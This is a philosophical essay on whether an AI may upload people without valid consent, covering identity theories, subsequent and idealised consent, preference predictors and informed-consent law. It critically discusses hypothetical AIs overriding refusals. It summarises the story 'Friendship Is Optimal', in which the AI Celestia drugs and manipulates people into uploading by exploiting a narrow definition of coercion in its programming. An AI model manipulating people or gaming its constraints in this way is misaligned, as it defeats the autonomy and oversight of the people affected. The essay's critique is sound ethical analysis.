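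Believing that you would survive an upload is different from consenting to it. Dina expects that the upload would be her, but she refuses because her mother needs her at home. If the AI scans her anyway, she survives, but it has permanently taken her out of the life she chose. That is more like kidnapping than killing, but still a serious wrong. Eli is dying and thinks that his upload would be somebody else. He says yes because he wants someone with his memories to finish his book. He would not survive the scan even though he consented to it, so the AI should treat his request as a request for help in dying. If the AI asked people only for a yes or a no, it would learn whether it had permission to scan them, but not whether the scan would kill them.

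Eli might love his upload as he would a son without identifying with it. Braddon-Mitchell and Miller imagine someone who cares as much about his girlfriend's future as about his own. This doesn't make him her, because he doesn't expect to have her experiences.

A person's stated opinion is not enough to settle whether they survive, either. Ana may call the upload "me" for months and then find herself saying goodbye the night before the scan. A conventionalist should take that as a sign that the scan might kill her. Ben may catch himself planning what his upload will do on Tuesday, and the AI might treat this as proof that he secretly identifies with the upload. If the AI were right, Ben, like Dina, would survive the scan but would still have refused it.

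### Whose attitudes count?

Miller describes two communities that know all the same facts about teletransportation. One treats whoever steps out of the machine as the person who stepped in, and the other doesn't. Each community is right about its own members. But if a community's practices settle who survives, they can override a person's own view. Ben would survive despite his protests if most of his neighbours treated uploads as the people they were before. If Ana moved to a town where everyone regards uploading as death, she would die in the scan even if she looked forward to waking up.

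Braddon-Mitchell and Miller reject this result. They imagine a man who thinks he would not survive entering a permanent vegetative state and wants his organs donated if that happens. After an accident, his family keeps his body alive, visits it and reads to it. On the philosopher Marya Schechtman's theory, these social practices can be enough for the body in the bed to be him. Braddon-Mitchell and Miller find it unpalatable that his own concerns should play effectively no part in whether he survives.

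Braddon-Mitchell and Miller conclude that "same person" has more than one sense. In the social sense, Ben's upload might be Ben, and his bank and his wife might treat it as him. In the sense that matters when someone thinks about his own future, only his own attitudes count. This gives Ben what he needs, but it is partly a decision about which sense should matter for which purpose. Braddon-Mitchell and Miller admit that communitarians may see no reason for a family to treat someone according to his view of himself, while people who value autonomy may think it should. So conventionalism by itself does not show that Ben's attitudes should prevail over his neighbours'.

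### Before the scan or after it?

Ben's upload will remember his childhood, regret his mistakes and feel sure that it is Ben. If such backward-looking attitudes count towards survival, they might make the upload Ben even though he expected to die. The philosopher Dean Zimmerman has used a similar idea to explain resurrection. On Johnston's account, God could create someone after a person's death who looked back on that person's life as her own, and that attitude would make her the same person. An AI that built uploads with the right memories would do much the same thing.

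Johnston objects that this lets the future determine how many people there were in the past. Suppose Ben sits in a chair on Monday and the AI scans him on Tuesday. If the upload's attitudes make it true that somebody survived the scan, and Ben's own attitudes make it true that somebody did not, then there were two people in the chair on Monday. If the AI had decided against the scan, there would have been only one. Johnston thinks the number of people in a chair on Monday should depend only on what has happened up to then.

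Miller accepts something close to the two-person result. Ben is right when he says "I will not survive", because he is talking about a person who lasts only as long as his body does. The upload is also right when it says "I survived", because it is talking about a longer-lasting person who shared Ben's earlier life.

Survival may also run in only one direction. Sider (2018), in *Asymmetric personal identity*, imagines a suburban man, Mitty, who gets up every night to fight crime and remembers nothing of it in the morning. At night he remembers his dull days and regrets what he did in them, but by day he could not look forward to his adventures even if somebody told him about them. Sider concludes that the crime-fighter was the suburban man, but that the suburban man will not be the crime-fighter. Ben might likewise say that his upload was Ben, but that Ben will not be the upload. The parallel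 is imperfect because Sider's example depends on repeated amnesia, which Ben does not experience. Still, it shows how an upload could have good reasons to regard Ben's past as its own without giving Ben, who has to decide before the scan, any reason to regard its future as his.

### Could the AI save Ben by changing his mind first?

If Ben would die because he doesn't identify with the upload, the AI could try to make him identify with it on Monday and scan him on Tuesday. On Monday, Ben cares about his body, which lasts until Tuesday, so by his own standard he survives the change in attitude. By Tuesday he cares about his mind, which continues in the upload, so by his new standard he survives the scan. If surviving each step is enough to survive both, Ben survives as the upload. But if Monday's attitudes determine everything that Monday's Ben can survive, he dies in the scan, because the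 upload does not have his body.

In *Temporal phase pluralism*, Braddon-Mitchell and West deal with such cases by allowing that several people can share one stretch of life. One person ends with Ben's body, and another continues in the upload. Miller explains that when Ben asks on Monday whether he will survive, his "I" could refer to either person. On this account, the AI can arrange for someone to survive, but it cannot truthfully give him an unqualified promise that he will.

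Braddon-Mitchell and Miller also prefer to judge each person's survival by that person's present attitudes, but they make an exception for someone who defers to his later self. Ben might say, "If good arguments change my mind, let my new view decide." He probably would not say this about a change of mind caused by a drug the AI had secretly given him. Unless Ben defers to his later view, changing his mind does not mean that his present self survives. Even if he does defer, the AI still needs his valid agreement to the scan, and how far it may go in persuading him is a separate question.

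### Can people survive anything by believing they will?

Miller imagines a community whose members are beheaded at a certain age. Each expects to continue as a particular large bird, and the others treat that bird as the same person. A visitor nearing that age learns of a herb that would make him anticipate a bird's experiences as the members do. It seems absurd that he could survive beheading by eating the herb.

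Miller discusses four replies. One is to accept that the visitor would survive, and to say that this seems absurd because the community's way of life is unfamiliar to us. She rejects this because it would make it impossible to be wrong about one's own survival. Another is that human beings may be psychologically incapable of such an attitude. Members of the community would then survive, but the visitor should not take the herb, because it would have to change him so much that he could not expect to survive. This reply doesn't satisfy Miller either, since anyone who did have the attitude would still be infallible about their own survival.

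She thinks either of the remaining replies would show that nobody survives as the bird. The first is that anticipating someone's experiences may require expecting that person to remember some of your own. In that case, people who don't expect the bird to remember any of their experiences are not really anticipating its experiences, and people who do expect this are mistaken about the bird. The second is that conventionalists can add a condition, so that survival requires both the right attitudes and a continuous mind.

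Braddon-Mitchell and Miller count a relation as survival only if someone could still care about it in the right way after ideal reflection, knowing the relevant facts. Someone who understood dustbins could not anticipate being one, because a dustbin has no experiences. Likewise, if uploads are not conscious, Ana would not survive uploading, however enthusiastic she is about it. Conventionalists therefore still have to ask whether uploads are conscious.

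The limit also gives the AI a new argument against Ben. He believes a fact about human animals makes his survival depend on his body. If conventionalists are right, there is no such fact, and the AI might claim that on ideal reflection he would stop caring about his body and identify with the upload. But Ana may be making the same kind of mistake if she thinks a fact about minds guarantees her survival. Braddon-Mitchell and Miller also hold that reasoning does not determine a person's most basic desires. It can remove an attitude that rests on an error, but Ben may understand everything they say and still care about remaining this living animal.

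Someone more firmly attached to her body than Ben is to his might identify with it as long as it is alive, even in a permanent coma. If survival requires a continuous mind, she is wrong, whatever she cares about. This version of the view therefore allows only some disagreements, and it leans towards the psychological side. Bělohrad (2015) raises a more general doubt in *Subjective Theories of Personal Identity and Practical Concerns*, arguing that it is unclear what defenders of attitude-based theories mean by "personal identity" at all.

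### If attitudes do not decide

Johnston now thinks that continued existence depends on a further fact, the persistence of an individual "embodied will", meaning a conscious subject who can value things and act to secure them. He does not think that people's present bodies are essential to them, so a new embodiment is possible in principle. This does not settle whether a scan followed by a computer model would preserve the same will.

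On a view like this, or on a standard biological or psychological theory, Ana's identification with the upload does not help make it her. If the theory implies that a destructive scan kills, then it implies that the scan kills Ana as well as Ben. Her consent would make the scan permissible, as consent to a fatal risk might, but no safer. Ben's refusal would still stand, whichever theory was true.

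Conventionalism matters even to an AI that thinks it is probably false. Suppose the AI gives a 50 per cent chance to a theory on which everybody survives uploading, 30 per cent to one on which nobody does, and 20 per cent to conventionalism, on which each person's own attitudes decide. Ana, who volunteers, then has a 70 per cent chance of surviving, and Ben, who objects, has a 50 per cent chance. Ben's chance is still well above the 4 per cent threshold in the expected-years argument, so the gap alone does not defeat that argument. But the AI cannot assume that someone who objects is as likely to survive as a volunteer.

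### If there is no fact of the matter

Perhaps nothing settles whether uploading is survival. According to Braddon-Mitchell and Miller, Sider argued in earlier work that bodily and psychological continuity are equally good candidates for what people mean by being the same person, and that the way people use the words doesn't determine which one they mean. If so, asking whether Ana survives is like asking exactly where a hill ends. Parfit (1993) likewise held that when a person divides into two, one can ask what would happen to him, but the question has no answer.

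Miller suspects that such gaps close when somebody uses the machine. The person who steps out will either feel responsible for the earlier person's actions or not, and other people will either treat the two as one person or not. She thinks people may have had these hidden dispositions all along, although nobody could have known beforehand. This is little help to someone deciding whether to step in. It is a particular problem for Chloe, who may have no attitude to her upload. If the AI scanned her to find out, it would be relying on an attitude that appeared only after the scan.

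An AI might argue that when survival is indeterminate, the choice belongs to nobody in particular. If no fact makes uploading fatal, there is no fact for Ben to be right about, and his refusal doesn't protect him from anything definite. The AI could add, following Parfit's *Is personal identity what matters?* (2007), that psychological continuity can still matter even when identity is indeterminate.

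But if there is no fact about whether Ben would survive uploading, the AI has not found a mistake in his reasoning either, and the case for rescuing him depended on his making one. Ben and the AI would differ only about what is worth preserving, and his attachment to his living body is no less rational than Ana's attachment to her memories. A choice can be justified without a hidden fact behind it, as when a man decides where he wants to be buried.

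Ana can therefore accept uploading even though it is not definitely survival, much as she could accept an ordinary risk. The AI may not upload Ben against his will, because uploading is not definitely harmless, even if it is not definitely killing. Even if nobody has the authority to settle whether people survive uploading, the AI can leave him in his body, where he is alive according to every theory.

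## Can predicted or later approval replace consent?

Ben has said no, but an AI that wanted to upload him could try three substitutes for his consent. It could estimate what he would answer if it asked him today (predicted consent) or if he knew more and had thought for longer (idealised consent). Or it could scan him and see whether the upload endorsed the procedure (later approval). Predicted consent gives the AI no grounds for uploading Ben, since the best estimate of his answer is the answer he gave. It matters more for Chloe, whom nobody has asked. Idealised consent and later approval put Ben at greater risk, because either could produce a yes while he is still saying no.

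### Consent that arrives afterwards

Parents often count on later approval, as when a father makes his daughter go to the dentist and expects her to be glad of it at thirty. Gerald Dworkin calls this "future-oriented consent", and compares parental paternalism to a wager that the child will come to see the restrictions as wise. He means it as a limit on what parents may do, and he thinks they have such power only because children cannot yet put off pleasures or judge their own interests well. Some idealist philosophers applied similar reasoning to adults, arguing that adults often reason as badly as children, so anyone who coerces them is only doing what those adults would do if fully rational, and is not really opposing their will. Dworkin sees nothing to gain from describing coercion this way.

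Rosemary Carter (1977), in *Justifying Paternalism*, gave consent after the fact a much larger role. She based the justification for coercing someone for their own good on that person's actual consent. *Paternalism and Subsequent Consent* (Van De Veer, 1979) describes her conditions: the person may consent explicitly, beforehand or afterwards, or may only be disposed to consent afterwards, either when asked or on learning a relevant fact. Mill's man on the unsafe bridge fits the last description, because he agreed to nothing in advance but will probably not object to the official who grabbed him once he learns that the bridge is rotten.

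Carter saw that people could abuse this. In her master's thesis, *A justification of paternalism* (1974), she argued that consent does not justify interference if the interferer obtained it by "warping" the person's preferences, or if it rests on a logical error or a lack of relevant information. Without such an exception, people could justify doing anything to others by brainwashing them into approving afterwards.

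Critics replied that approval cannot apply retroactively. Van De Veer found it "surpassingly mysterious" that someone's consent on Tuesday could remove a right she had on Monday. Gunderson (2008), in *Genetic Engineering and the Consent of Future Persons*, borrows an example from the philosopher Tziporah Kasachkoff. If a thief takes your property and you later approve, your approval does not turn the theft into a loan. Gunderson adds that people need a right against unwanted treatment before the treatment starts. The right would protect them very little if a doctor could operate first and find out afterwards whether they approved.

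Chwang (2009) agrees with Carter in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*. He thinks consenting to something means not minding it, in the sense of giving up any claim to compensation, and that people can take this attitude to the past as easily as to the future. He also argues that the usual objections to subsequent consent apply to consent given in advance too. For example, a brainwasher can extract agreement in advance, but nobody concludes from this that all such agreement is worthless.

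Even if Chwang is right, later approval is a poor defence for an AI that scans Ben. Chwang himself distinguishes consent from gratitude. In Van De Veer's example, a gang knocks a man out and ties him up, making him miss a plane that then explodes. The man is glad he missed it, but he can still press charges. Similarly, people whose grandparents met because of a war can be glad to exist without approving of the war. Ben's upload might likewise enjoy the simulated town and still hold that the AI wronged Ben.

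Chwang also considers an example in which Don Juan forces himself on women who refuse him, with good reason to think they will accept it afterwards. Most people would call this rape, whatever the women said later. Chwang suspects that the example confuses consent with gratitude. For readers who disagree, he suggests that a refusal at the time outweighs consent at any other time in sexual matters, which he treats as a special case because they are so intimate. It is hard to see why a refusal should count for less when a procedure would destroy the person's brain.

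Another objection is that the person may die before approving. If an official drags a woman off a bridge and lightning kills her a minute later, she never approves. Chwang answers that the official needs only a reasonable expectation of approval, just as a surgeon needs only a reasonable belief that her patient agreed to the operation. But the official doesn't cause the lightning, whereas if Ben is right about uploading, the AI's scan would kill him. So the AI can expect Ben to approve later only if it assumes he would survive, which is the point in dispute.

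### What would Ben's upload say?

Ben's upload may say "I survived" whether or not Ben did, so it is unclear whose approval the AI would have. If the upload is Ben, he has changed his mind, but if it is someone else, that person has approved of a procedure that killed Ben. Chwang wonders whether consent after the fact might be a kind of forgiveness. Even so, an upload who isn't Ben could not forgive the AI on Ben's behalf, just as a son can forgive his father's killer only for the son's own loss.

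The upload may not approve. In *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025) surveyed people who work on preserving the dead in the hope of reviving them. One respondent said that a faithful emulation of someone who was enthusiastic about emulation would remain so "by definition". They expected an emulation of someone with philosophical reservations to be uncomfortable and unhappy when it learned what it was running on, unless the person had made peace with the possibility beforehand.

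So Ana's upload will be delighted because Ana was. A faithful emulation of Ben would wake with Ben's convictions, including that nobody survives a destructive scan, and would remember refusing. It might say that Ben was dead and that it was someone else. It might also find this impossible to believe, since it would remember Ben's childhood as its own. But Ben knew before the scan that his upload would have those memories, and he did not think they would show that he had survived. An upload that reasons as Ben did will not think so either. If it dismissed Ben's objection and welcomed the upload within an hour, the AI would have grounds to suspect that the copy was faulty.

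An upload's objection would come too late to be of much use. The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism* discusses a man who condemns the people who pulled him off an unsafe bridge. On that account, his protest does not show that they were wrong to do it, provided they did not know he would object, but it does make any further interference wrong. His protest is still useful because he can return to the bridge if they stop interfering, whereas Ben's upload cannot return to Ben's body. The AI also fails the account's condition, because it knew that Ben objected.

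The AI might have a stronger case if it waited. After a year, the upload may have friends and a job, and may sincerely say that it no longer minds. Carter's exception for warped preferences might not apply, because the AI need not have tampered with anything. But the AI would be seeking approval from a mind that it created, whose surroundings it chose and whose electricity it supplies. McKenzie and colleagues mention the worry that an emulated mind could run on a system controlled by someone who does not have its interests at heart. Even if the AI is kind, the upload cannot go back, which gives it good reason to make peace with what happened.

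Chwang would ask whether the change of mind came through the upload's own reasoning or bypassed it, as brainwashing does. Suppose it came through the upload's reasoning. Ben's refusal and the upload's approval are then both competent and considered, and they conflict. Chwang reports that, for people who keep changing their minds, Joel Feinberg proposed following whichever decision they made most voluntarily, and perhaps the earlier one in a tie. By that rule, Ben's refusal stands even if he and the upload are the same person.

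### Choosing to become someone with different tastes

Later approval would be a doubtful guide even if everyone agreed that people survive uploading. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul discusses experiences that teach people something they could not have learned in any other way and also change what they care about. Her main everyday example is having a first child. She also imagines that your friends have all become vampires. They tell you that it is marvellous, that you can't understand it as a human, and that they would never go back. But they are judging vampire life by vampire tastes, which you don't yet have. Paul argues that in such cases you cannot choose rationally by imagining how each life would feel and picking the better one, but you can still choose based on whether you want to discover what the new life is like.

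Uploads who recommend uploading are like the vampire friends. Living as software might change people a lot, since an upload could perhaps run at different speeds or pause for a century. Their recommendation shows that they like being uploads, and Ben may well believe them, but it does not show that he has reason, by his present standards, to join them. If an AI could always appeal to the standards a person will have afterwards, it could justify any change that left people content, including changes that nearly everyone would now dread.

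Gerald Dworkin noticed a similar difficulty with seat belts. A man knows the risks but says that fastening the belt is too much trouble. After a serious accident, he would probably admit that it wasn't. Dworkin points out that this predicts how the man will later value things, rather than what will happen to him, and that people are more reluctant to accept interference on such grounds. Dworkin's driver at least keeps most of his values, and if the journey is safe, he loses only the few seconds it takes to fasten and unfasten the belt. The AI would be doing something Ben can never undo, based on a forecast of what his upload will value.

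Paul's suggestion also leaves the choice to the person who has to live with it. Ana can decide that she wants to find out what being an upload is like, but an AI's curiosity on Ben's behalf does not make him curious. Paul's examples also assume that you would still be you after becoming a vampire, whereas Ben thinks that someone else would find out what being an upload is like.

### How well can anyone predict an answer?

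Chloe has expressed no view, so the AI might try to work out what she would say. Doctors face a similar problem with unconscious patients who left no instructions. In many countries, a relative is supposed to choose as the patient would have chosen, a standard known as substituted judgement. Researchers test how well relatives do this by asking people what treatment they would want in imaginary situations and having their relatives guess the answers. Shalowitz and colleagues reviewed such studies in 2006 and found that relatives were right 68 per cent of the time, a figure that *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) still relies on. For a yes-or-no choice, a coin toss would be right 50 per cent of the time. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, a paper from 2026, claims that relatives do no better than chance, which is hard to reconcile with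 the older figure.

According to *I Wish I Knew*, a 2025 study of older couples, earlier research suggests that discussing a patient's wishes beforehand makes relatives less likely to answer "I don't know" when asked to predict them, but not much more accurate. Prediction can also be difficult because patients change their minds. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30 per cent of patients changed their preferences unpredictably.

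*From inferring preferences to enabling choice* recounts how the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a statistical alternative, the Patient Preference Predictor, in 2014. Researchers would survey large numbers of people about their treatment preferences and record details such as their age, religion and occupation. A model would then use the answers of similar people to estimate what an unconscious patient wanted. Critics complained that this treats a patient as just a member of her demographic group. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposed further training a language model on material by or about the individual patient, such as her emails, blog posts and medical records.

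That group had not finished or formally tested a prototype when it answered its critics two years later. In that reply, *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues cite a prototype that other researchers built with somewhat different methods and described in *NEJM AI*. Its accuracy reached 70.6 per cent, slightly above the usual figure for relatives. They also cite a study in which a language model given interviews with people predicted their attitudes and preferences with about 85 per cent accuracy, close to how consistently people repeat their own answers after two weeks. Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, objects that the interview study is weak evidence for the proposed predictor, because the researchers put each person's interview directly into the model's prompt, while the predictor would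 have to learn from years of scattered writing through training.

Marchegiani's main objection is a dilemma. If a patient's messages clearly show what she wanted, her family would do better to read them, with their dates and context, than to consult a model that cannot distinguish a joke from a considered wish. If they don't, the model will still produce an answer from patterns in its general training data, such as a correlation between ordering Chinese food, watching horror films and refusing life support. That guess could be right, but it would not be based on the patient's own values, and it might be convincing because it would be written in her style. Marchegiani would prefer a program that finds the patient's relevant statements and quotes them.

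The second side of this dilemma applies to Chloe. She has never thought about uploading, so none of her messages mention it. Marchegiani counts remarks about risk or religion as relevant evidence, and the AI might find some of those, but it could not learn from them whether Chloe thinks she could live in a computer. A model trained on her emails would be a simulation, like the model of the diarist. It might write a letter in Chloe's voice accepting the upload, even though she had never considered it.

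An AI that applies predictions to a whole population will also make many mistakes. Suppose that 10,000 people have not stated a choice, and that 2,000 of them would agree to uploading and 8,000 would refuse. A predictor that is right 70 per cent of the time about each group will label 1,400 of the willing people and 2,400 of the unwilling people as willing. If the AI scans everyone with that label, 63 per cent of them will be people who would have refused. Even with 99 per cent accuracy, it would scan 80 people who would have refused. Doctors accept errors in substituted judgement because they must decide whether to treat an unconscious patient, and either choice can be wrong. The AI can't justify errors this way in Chloe's case, because she is in the next room and can speak.

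Doctors also can't always check a prediction of a patient's wishes by asking her after she recovers. Earp and colleagues observe that her answer may differ from the one she would have given before her illness, and that after a transformative experience she may not even be the same person. An AI would face an extreme form of this problem if it scanned Chloe based on a prediction of her wishes and then asked her upload whether the prediction was right.

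### Would perfect accuracy make asking unnecessary?

*Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides substituted judgement into the factual question of what the patient would have decided and the moral claim that the right choice is the one she would have made. A perfect predictor would settle the factual question. But the moral claim applies to adults who have lost the capacity to decide, and for everyone else the ordinary rule is to go by what they actually want.

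There is some case for not asking people whether they want to be uploaded. Philosophers disagree about whether consent is an act, such as saying yes, or a state of mind. If it is a state of mind, a perfect predictor might detect consent that already exists. Friends treat each other roughly this way in small matters. A friend who knows you well does nothing wrong by taking milk from your fridge without calling you at work. If Ana had privately decided to upload, an AI that knew this would at least be acting on her decision.

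The predictor correctly predicts what Chloe would decide if asked, but she hasn't decided, so she doesn't yet have the state of mind that is supposed to constitute consent. As Chwang notes, having no attitude towards something is different from not minding it. Similarly, a registrar who knows for certain that a couple will say "I do" on Saturday cannot marry them before they say it.

Asking also gives Chloe control over what happens. She might agree but want to wait until after her daughter's wedding, or insist on gradual replacement, or change her mind at the last minute. A defender of prediction could answer that a perfect predictor foresees all of this, so the AI can wait for the wedding and use the method she would have chosen. Chloe would then wake up to learn that the AI had carried out her biggest decision before she made it. Mill would say that she had lost something even if the decision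 was right, because it was hers to make. If uploading is death, she would also have died without knowing it was about to happen or saying goodbye to anyone.

Chloe's answer may also depend on how the question is put. Critics of the personalised predictor point out that language models can change their answers when a prompt is reworded or made more polite, and Earp and colleagues reply that human beings are sensitive to framing too. Chloe might say yes to "Would you like to live for a thousand years?" and no to "May I destroy your brain and start a program that remembers being you?" Even with a perfect predictor that got both answers right, the AI would have to choose which question to use, and that choice would determine her answer. In a real conversation, she could at least respond to the first question by asking what living that long would involve.

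To be right about Chloe every time, the predictor might have to emulate her brain instead of imitating her prose. If emulations are conscious, the AI would have uploaded a copy of Chloe without her permission to find out whether she would consent.

An AI with a perfect predictor might also learn that Ben, who is forty, will agree to uploading when he is eighty. The AI still has no permission to scan him at forty, since he may agree at eighty only because he will have much less to lose by then.

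### "Fine with on reflection"

Greenblatt's exception for uploads that people would be fine with on reflection appears in a footnote about what to count as a death. In the discussion, he conceded such cases are messy, especially when an AI uploads someone because it knows they would be fine with it on reflection. Another participant thought most people would, on reflection, choose uploading if it offered a far better life, but would consider it closer to death than to survival by their present beliefs and values.

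"On reflection" is ambiguous, partly because it can refer to two different times. If the upload reflects after the scan, this is later approval and has the same problems. If Ben's view is the one he would reach by thinking longer before the scan, this is idealised consent. The two can give different answers, since Ben might refuse even after a century of thought in his own body, while his upload might be content within a month. Greenblatt was estimating a death toll, and a rough category may be good enough for that. An AI that treated the footnote as permission to upload people would have to specify whose reflection it meant.

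The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (not Gerald Dworkin) made the best-known objection to hypothetical agreement in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977). John Rawls had derived principles of justice from what people would agree to if they did not know their own place in society, and Dworkin replied that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. He imagines that on Monday, not knowing what his painting is worth, he would have sold it for $100 if somebody had offered. On Tuesday he learns that it is valuable. Nobody can make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday on the ground that he would have agreed on Monday.

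The painting example is easy to accept because the imaginary seller knows less than the real one. Idealised consent has more appeal because the imaginary Ben knows more than the real one. If Dworkin had been refusing a good price out of ignorance, his friends might reasonably have said that he would sell if he knew the facts. That would have been a reason to tell him the facts, but it would not have entitled them to take the painting and leave the money on his table.

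Carter's theory allows interference when a person would consent if they learned a relevant fact. This is plausible when someone is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and there is no time to talk. But there is plenty of time to talk to Ben, so if some fact or argument would change his mind, the AI can present it and ask him again.

Ben might agree to uploading only after three hundred years of study, or with a much better memory, so the AI cannot simply explain the argument to him now. The Ben who agrees would then be very different from the real one. He may be wiser, but he may also have stopped caring about his wife, his garden and his body. Gerald Dworkin warns that disputes about what rational people would agree to may actually be disagreements about values. An AI that thinks it irrational to care about one's body will predict that a perfectly rational Ben would stop caring about his.

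If idealised answers override actual ones, Ana's yes doesn't settle whether the AI should upload her either. The AI might calculate that after three hundred years she would become a convinced biological theorist, and refuse to upload her because of a change of mind she hasn't had. What people actually wanted would count only as evidence of what their improved versions would want.

### Different routes to different answers

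Idealised consent also assumes that reflection leads to one answer. But if Ben took a year off to think about survival, his answer could depend on which case he read first. In one version of that year, he starts with Dave, whose brain is replaced by devices one per cent at a time, and becomes convinced that no step could kill anybody. When he later reads about BioDave sitting unharmed in the chair while DigiDave wakes in the computer, he treats it as a puzzle to explain away. In another version, he reads about BioDave first, becomes convinced that a copy is somebody else, and treats the gradual case as the puzzle. He ends up willing to upload in the first version and unwilling in the second, though he has heard the same arguments in both and nobody has lied to him.

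The company Ben keeps could matter as much as order. He might spend his year in a town where half of his neighbours were uploads, and come to like them. He would learn a lot about uploads, but he would also change partly out of affection, and it is unclear whether an ideal process of reflection should include that. Some restrictions are easy to defend, such as bans on drugs, threats and false information. But they still allow many different processes of reflection, and an AI that chose among them could often choose what Ben concluded.

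One could require that every reasonable route lead to a yes. That would be a demanding standard, and there is little reason to expect Ben to meet it, since philosophers who have spent their careers on these arguments still disagree. The AI might settle for less. It might model a thousand routes and find that Ben agrees at the end of 700 of them. This would be an interesting fact about how persuadable he is, but it would not amount to 70 per cent of a permission, any more than a customer who would have bought a car from seven salesmen out of ten owes the dealer 70 per cent of the price. It would not be a 70 per cent chance of surviving, either. (Proposals to combine the idealised wishes of all humanity start from individual answers that are already this unsettled.)

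Ben could choose in advance how he would think about uploading, by naming the books he would read and the people he would talk to, and say that he would accept whatever he concluded. That statement would count for a lot, because he would actually have made it. But if he is willing to do that reading and talking, he can do the thinking himself, and the AI can ask him at the end.

An AI that can predict people well should use its predictions to decide what to tell them. It can show Ben an argument that it predicts would change his mind. If it predicts that Ana would withdraw her consent after hearing about BioDave, it should tell her about him before scanning her.

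## When does a yes to uploading count as consent?

If the AI asks everyone in town instead of guessing, many people will say yes. But some may say it because they are drunk, think they can come back, or have had their water cut off by the AI. Doctors and lawyers generally hold that a patient's yes authorises a procedure only if she has the capacity to decide, the doctor has disclosed what matters, she has understood it and she agrees voluntarily. Ana's yes seems to meet all four conditions, but a clever AI could formally satisfy each condition while defeating its purpose.

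### Capacity

Under England's Mental Capacity Act 2005, an adult can make a decision for herself if she can understand the relevant information, remember it long enough to decide, weigh it up and communicate her answer. Making an unwise decision does not show that she lacks capacity. Most adults would pass this test for uploading. A small child would not, and a severely depressed man might not either, if he could no longer weigh any reason for staying as he is. People with early dementia are a painful case because each month they lose more of what a scan could record and more of their ability to ask for one.

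Some ethicists think people need more decision-making capacity to make riskier choices. Which choice is riskier here depends on whether people survive uploading. An AI that was sure they do would see refusal as the risky choice and question Ben more closely than Ana, while an AI with a biological theory of survival would do the reverse. But both could agree that a scan is permanent, while someone who refuses can change their mind later, so if either answer needs closer checking, it is the yes.

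### Must the AI say that survival is disputed?

In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court heard the case of a diabetic woman whose obstetrician had not mentioned a 9 to 10 per cent risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. The obstetrician thought that serious harm was unlikely and that women who heard about the risk would ask for a caesarean. The court held that doctors must normally disclose any risk that a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider significant. By that standard, the AI must tell Ana that informed people disagree about whether she would survive uploading, however confident it is that she would. If hearing this might put her off, that is a reason to tell her, because it suggests the disagreement is significant to her decision.

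The leading biological and psychological theories agree that a patient survives a general anaesthetic, but they disagree about whether a person survives uploading. This difference is a reason to warn people about the disagreement before uploading, even though surgeons don't warn patients about every philosophical theory. For example, surgeons don't mention that someone who thinks a person is an unbroken stream of experience might say that an anaesthetic kills.

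The philosopher Susan Schneider's *Artificial You* (2019) is partly about what buyers of such technologies should ask. It opens with an imaginary shopping trip for brain enhancements, and The Philosophers' Magazine's review notes her worry that at some stage the enhanced customer would no longer be you. In *Who Wants to Be a Cyborg?*, an interview with the journalist John Horgan, Schneider defends augmented intelligence and radically longer lives but doubts that uploading is a route to immortality. *Artificial You* recommends "metaphysical humility" about claims that a mind can move to a new substrate. But, as Times Higher Education's review points out, it doesn't give developers and regulators concrete rules.

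A rule in its spirit would forbid the AI from saying that it "transfers" or "moves" people, since those words assume that the people survive. The AI would have to say that the scan destroys the brain, that a program with the person's memories then starts, and that people who agree on all this still disagree about whether the person has died. It should add that happy uploads can't settle the question. Schneider told Horgan she suspects that people can eventually learn whether microchips can support consciousness, and she proposes two tests. If such a test were a few years away, Ana should know that too, because waiting might let her avoid one of the risks.

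It also matters who tells Ana about uploading. The AI supplies the procedure and may want her to accept it, and the uploads who recommend it can't go back. Mill thought people should hear an opinion from those who actually believe it, so Ana should hear the case against uploading from Ben or someone else who believes it.

### Can anyone understand this risk?

If a surgeon tells Ana that one patient in a hundred dies, she can picture a hundred patients and one death. She can't picture the risk of uploading this way, because everyone may survive or everyone may die, and both outcomes would look the same from the outside. She also can't easily imagine the bad outcome. When she pictures the morning after the scan, she pictures herself waking up in the simulated town, because there is nothing to picture if she isn't there. So she may be able to explain both the theory that she would survive and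 the theory that she would die, and still feel that only the first applies to her.

Ana can consent to uploading if she understands what she is risking, even if she doesn't know which philosophical theory is true. Requiring her to know would be too strict, because then nobody could consent. People consent to anaesthetics without understanding consciousness, and a dying woman should not lose her only chance because philosophers still disagree. The AI could check Ana's understanding by asking her to explain why Ben refuses. If she says he is scared of computers, she hasn't understood. If she says that he expects somebody else to wake up, that he might be right, and that she would then be dead, she probably understands as well as anyone can.

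### The AI in "Friendship Is Optimal"

*Friendship Is Optimal* is a story the writer Iceman began publishing online in 2012. In TV Tropes' summary, a programmer named Hanna builds an AI to run an online My Little Pony game. The AI appears as the pony Princess Celestia, and its only goal is to satisfy everybody's values "through friendship and ponies". Celestia invents destructive uploading because she can satisfy people more completely once they live inside the game. Her programming forbids her to upload people without their consent or to coerce them into giving it, but it doesn't require that the consent be informed, and it defines coercion narrowly.

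Celestia rarely lies outright. She persuades David, who is lonely, by talking about his failures with women. Lars, who works on the game and despises ponies, gets drunk on a single virtual beer at an uploading centre, apparently because she has put alcohol into his bloodstream. She then talks him into agreeing. He objects that arranging events until people agree amounts to coercing them, and she answers that it isn't coercion by the definition in her program. As more people upload, essential jobs go undone and money buys less, so life gets worse for everyone who stays. The last man on Earth never agrees, and she never scans him. After he dies, she turns the planet into computers.

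Celestia has a recorded yes from Lars, David and a child called Rachel, but a recorded yes isn't always valid consent. Lars lacks the capacity to consent. David's consent is doubtful because he is lonely and Celestia chose which facts to tell him for their effect on him. Rachel, who runs away from an abusive mother and uploads, would also lack capacity, though she has better reasons to leave than either of them.

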